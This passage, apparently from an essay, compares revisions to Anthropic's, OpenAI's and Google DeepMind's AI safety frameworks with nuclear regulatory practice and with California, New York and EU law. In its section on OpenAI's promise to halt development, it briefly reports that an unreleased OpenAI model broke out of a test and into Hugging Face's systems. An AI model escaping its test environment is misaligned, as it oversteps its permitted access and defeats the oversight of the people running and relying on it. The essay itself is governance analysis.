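That warning matters when judging how much Anthropic gave up. Its promise was never as strong as a license condition, because the company could withdraw it whenever its board agreed. But withdrawing it brought bad publicity, and that deterrent may have been most of the promise's value. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, because the company changed the text before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

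The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some used only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. When it meets or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves, for example, a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards, which the company completed in October 2026, almost three months early. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

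The new text faced its first serious test within nine months, over the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that in safety documentation dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. These assessments can both be true because the filing concerned a trend rather than a single model.

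The difference affects what Anthropic has to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so a finding about expected progress may not trigger one. The 2025 version required safeguards at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had pledged to have them in place before going ahead. In the 2026 version, Anthropic lists its own plans and recommends the stricter measures, such as security against the strongest state attackers, to the industry.

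### Changes Anthropic called minor

Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions more closely resemble the changes to the nuclear rules. The original policy required a full round of safety tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods.

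Anthropic gave a reason based on experience for allowing longer gaps between tests, which the NRC did not do when it approved longer audit intervals at Beaver Valley. But Anthropic was judging its own request, just after missing the old deadline. Under 10 CFR 50.54(a), a nuclear licensee would have had to convince a reviewer that the longer gaps were acceptable.

Another revision narrowed the list of attackers that Anthropic's security had to withstand. Before May 14, 2025, the standard for its more dangerous models excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the main danger was many people misusing a model through its public service, so it mattered little if a few employees could steal the model. Eight days later, it announced that it had applied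 the standard to a new model. The argument may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard partly to match the security it already had.

The company also decides how to describe its changes. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.1 as mostly clarification but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 changed that threshold again, so that AI that greatly speeds up research does not meet it if other factors keep overall progress constant. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, and required Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from the public report. The changelog lists these changes with reasons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the changes, whereas Boston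 Edison's 1984 report to the NRC gave much less information.

### OpenAI and the persuasion category

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability, including persuasion. A model reached the highest level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

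In the new text, OpenAI limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not qualify and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

The blogger TheZvi found this argument unconvincing in his detailed review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society had to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, to assess the argument, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. The model's opinion is poor evidence, but his main point is stronger, because a risk that needs action from others can also need action from the developer.

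The April revision also added requirements for OpenAI to prepare reports on whether its safeguards were good enough and to protect against misbehavior by some powerful models that it used only inside the company. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to internal use but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

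Persuasion then returned as a legal requirement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and OpenAI's 2026 legal framework includes it. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability levels for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's framework therefore covers the subject again but without a threshold, much as Beaver Valley's license kept most of its list of audit subjects after the audit intervals were removed.

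### OpenAI's promise to halt development

In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of models with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

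On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached this level. Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks and was still holding off on its largest planned run of that type. Many Astra projects remained paused until they met stricter security rules, while others continued under those rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

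The rewrite does not seem to have come in time. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether its new security rules met a "Critical standard" that OpenAI itself set. In some respects it went further than the framework required. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But a company can easily drop measures that appear only in a blog post. Millstone's owner, by contrast, was less cautious in practice than in its documents. In both cases, an outsider who read the official text would have had a poor idea of what the company was doing.

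### Google DeepMind's condition on competitors

Google DeepMind's first framework set out the safeguards the company would aim for as its models became more capable. The February 2025 revision recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and added that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google reasoned that one company's safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies have them.

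This is partly true of theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's. It is a weaker reason for a company to relax safeguards on a model more capable than its rivals'. The condition also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others, which is the danger GovAI saw in Anthropic's rewrite a year later.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more limited version. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement requirement makes this a better rule than an open condition like Google's, though OpenAI would still judge the overall risk itself.

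The third version of Google's safety framework again added duties. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than a set amount of computation must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

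The law covers changes that strengthen or weaken a framework, and it does not require a company to label a change as a weakening. The company's justification does not need a state official's approval. A developer that halved its testing could comply by publishing the revised framework with a paragraph explaining why.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The act also provides for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's duties were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so they were not yet binding in December 2026.

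The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers can show that they do so by following the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art, record how and why they change them, and reassess them at least every 12 months. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office access to each update within five business days of confirming it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines. The Act is the nearest thing in AI to Appendix B, because developers must reduce risks whatever they write in their frameworks.

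The choice of document for a commitment matters as much in AI as it did at Fermi 2. Anthropic states that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI also has a separate legal framework. California's rule on modifications therefore probably does not apply directly to changes in the documents people usually mean when they discuss these companies' safety commitments. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could not safely publish one policy and follow another, although it could revise the published policy first.

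Like 50.54(a), California's requirement that a company comply with its own framework gives the company a reason to promise little. In its legal framework, for example, OpenAI writes that it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks. If a regulator had to approve the text, it could require OpenAI to write "will" instead.

Federal rules were still only proposals in late 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonized rules on developers' transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that can test models before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. That power would let the government stop a dangerous project even if the company had rewritten its framework to allow it.

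### The two fields compared

The comparison below comes directly from the two sets of rules and the companies' documents. The nuclear columns describe the rules for review committees at an existing plant.

| | Committee rule in the license | Committee rule in the quality assurance program | AI safety framework, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for judging a weakening | The current license text | The commitments the NRC last accepted | California: none. EU: the state of the art |
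| Approval before a change | NRC | NRC for a reduction in commitment, with exceptions since 1999, or acceptance by default after 60 days | No regulator; the company's leaders or board |
| Notice | Public, before the change | To the NRC only: before a reduction, after other changes | California: public, within 30 days. EU: to the AI Office, within five business days |
| Public hearing | On request, sometimes after the change | None | None |
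| Legal minimum that survives any change | 10 CFR 50.36, which lists "review and audit" | Appendix B, which does not require a committee | California: a published framework that the company follows. EU: a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |

AI developers do best at giving public notice of changes. A reader can find out within a month, and usually the same day, that Anthropic has changed its safety policy, and can read the reasons. But an NRC reviewer can refuse a change, whereas publicity puts pressure on a company only if enough people read the changes and care about them.

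### Where the parallel fails

Moving nuclear committee rules into quality assurance programs took them out of the license and removed some of their legal protection. AI safety frameworks, by contrast, began as voluntary policies and have since become subject to some legal duties. Anthropic did not need permission to withdraw its pledge in 2026, nor had it needed permission in 2023. An AI developer that weakens its framework may therefore be breaking a promise to the public without escaping any legal control.

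A reduction-in-commitment test for AI would also need an accepted framework to compare changes against and a standard for what an adequate framework contains. The NRC can call a change a reduction because it has accepted an earlier text and because ANSI N18.7 describes what an adequate committee does. No American regulator has accepted an AI framework, and there is no settled standard for how often to test a model or which results should stop a release. If a state began enforcing the current frameworks, it would hold each company to its own promises, so the most cautious developer would be the most restricted.

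Competition makes this worse. Nuclear licensees never argued for weaker committees because a rival had them, and they had little reason to, since the NRC enforced the same regulations against everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. A legal minimum for all developers would remove much of the justification for these clauses. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

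AI rules also change much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. A regulator working at the pace of the NRC's review of Nuclear Management Company's program would still have been reviewing the first version when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. A rule that required approval only for reductions would have caused less delay. Anthropic would have needed approval to withdraw its pledge and to circulate Risk Reports more narrowly, but it could have given its trust new powers without waiting.
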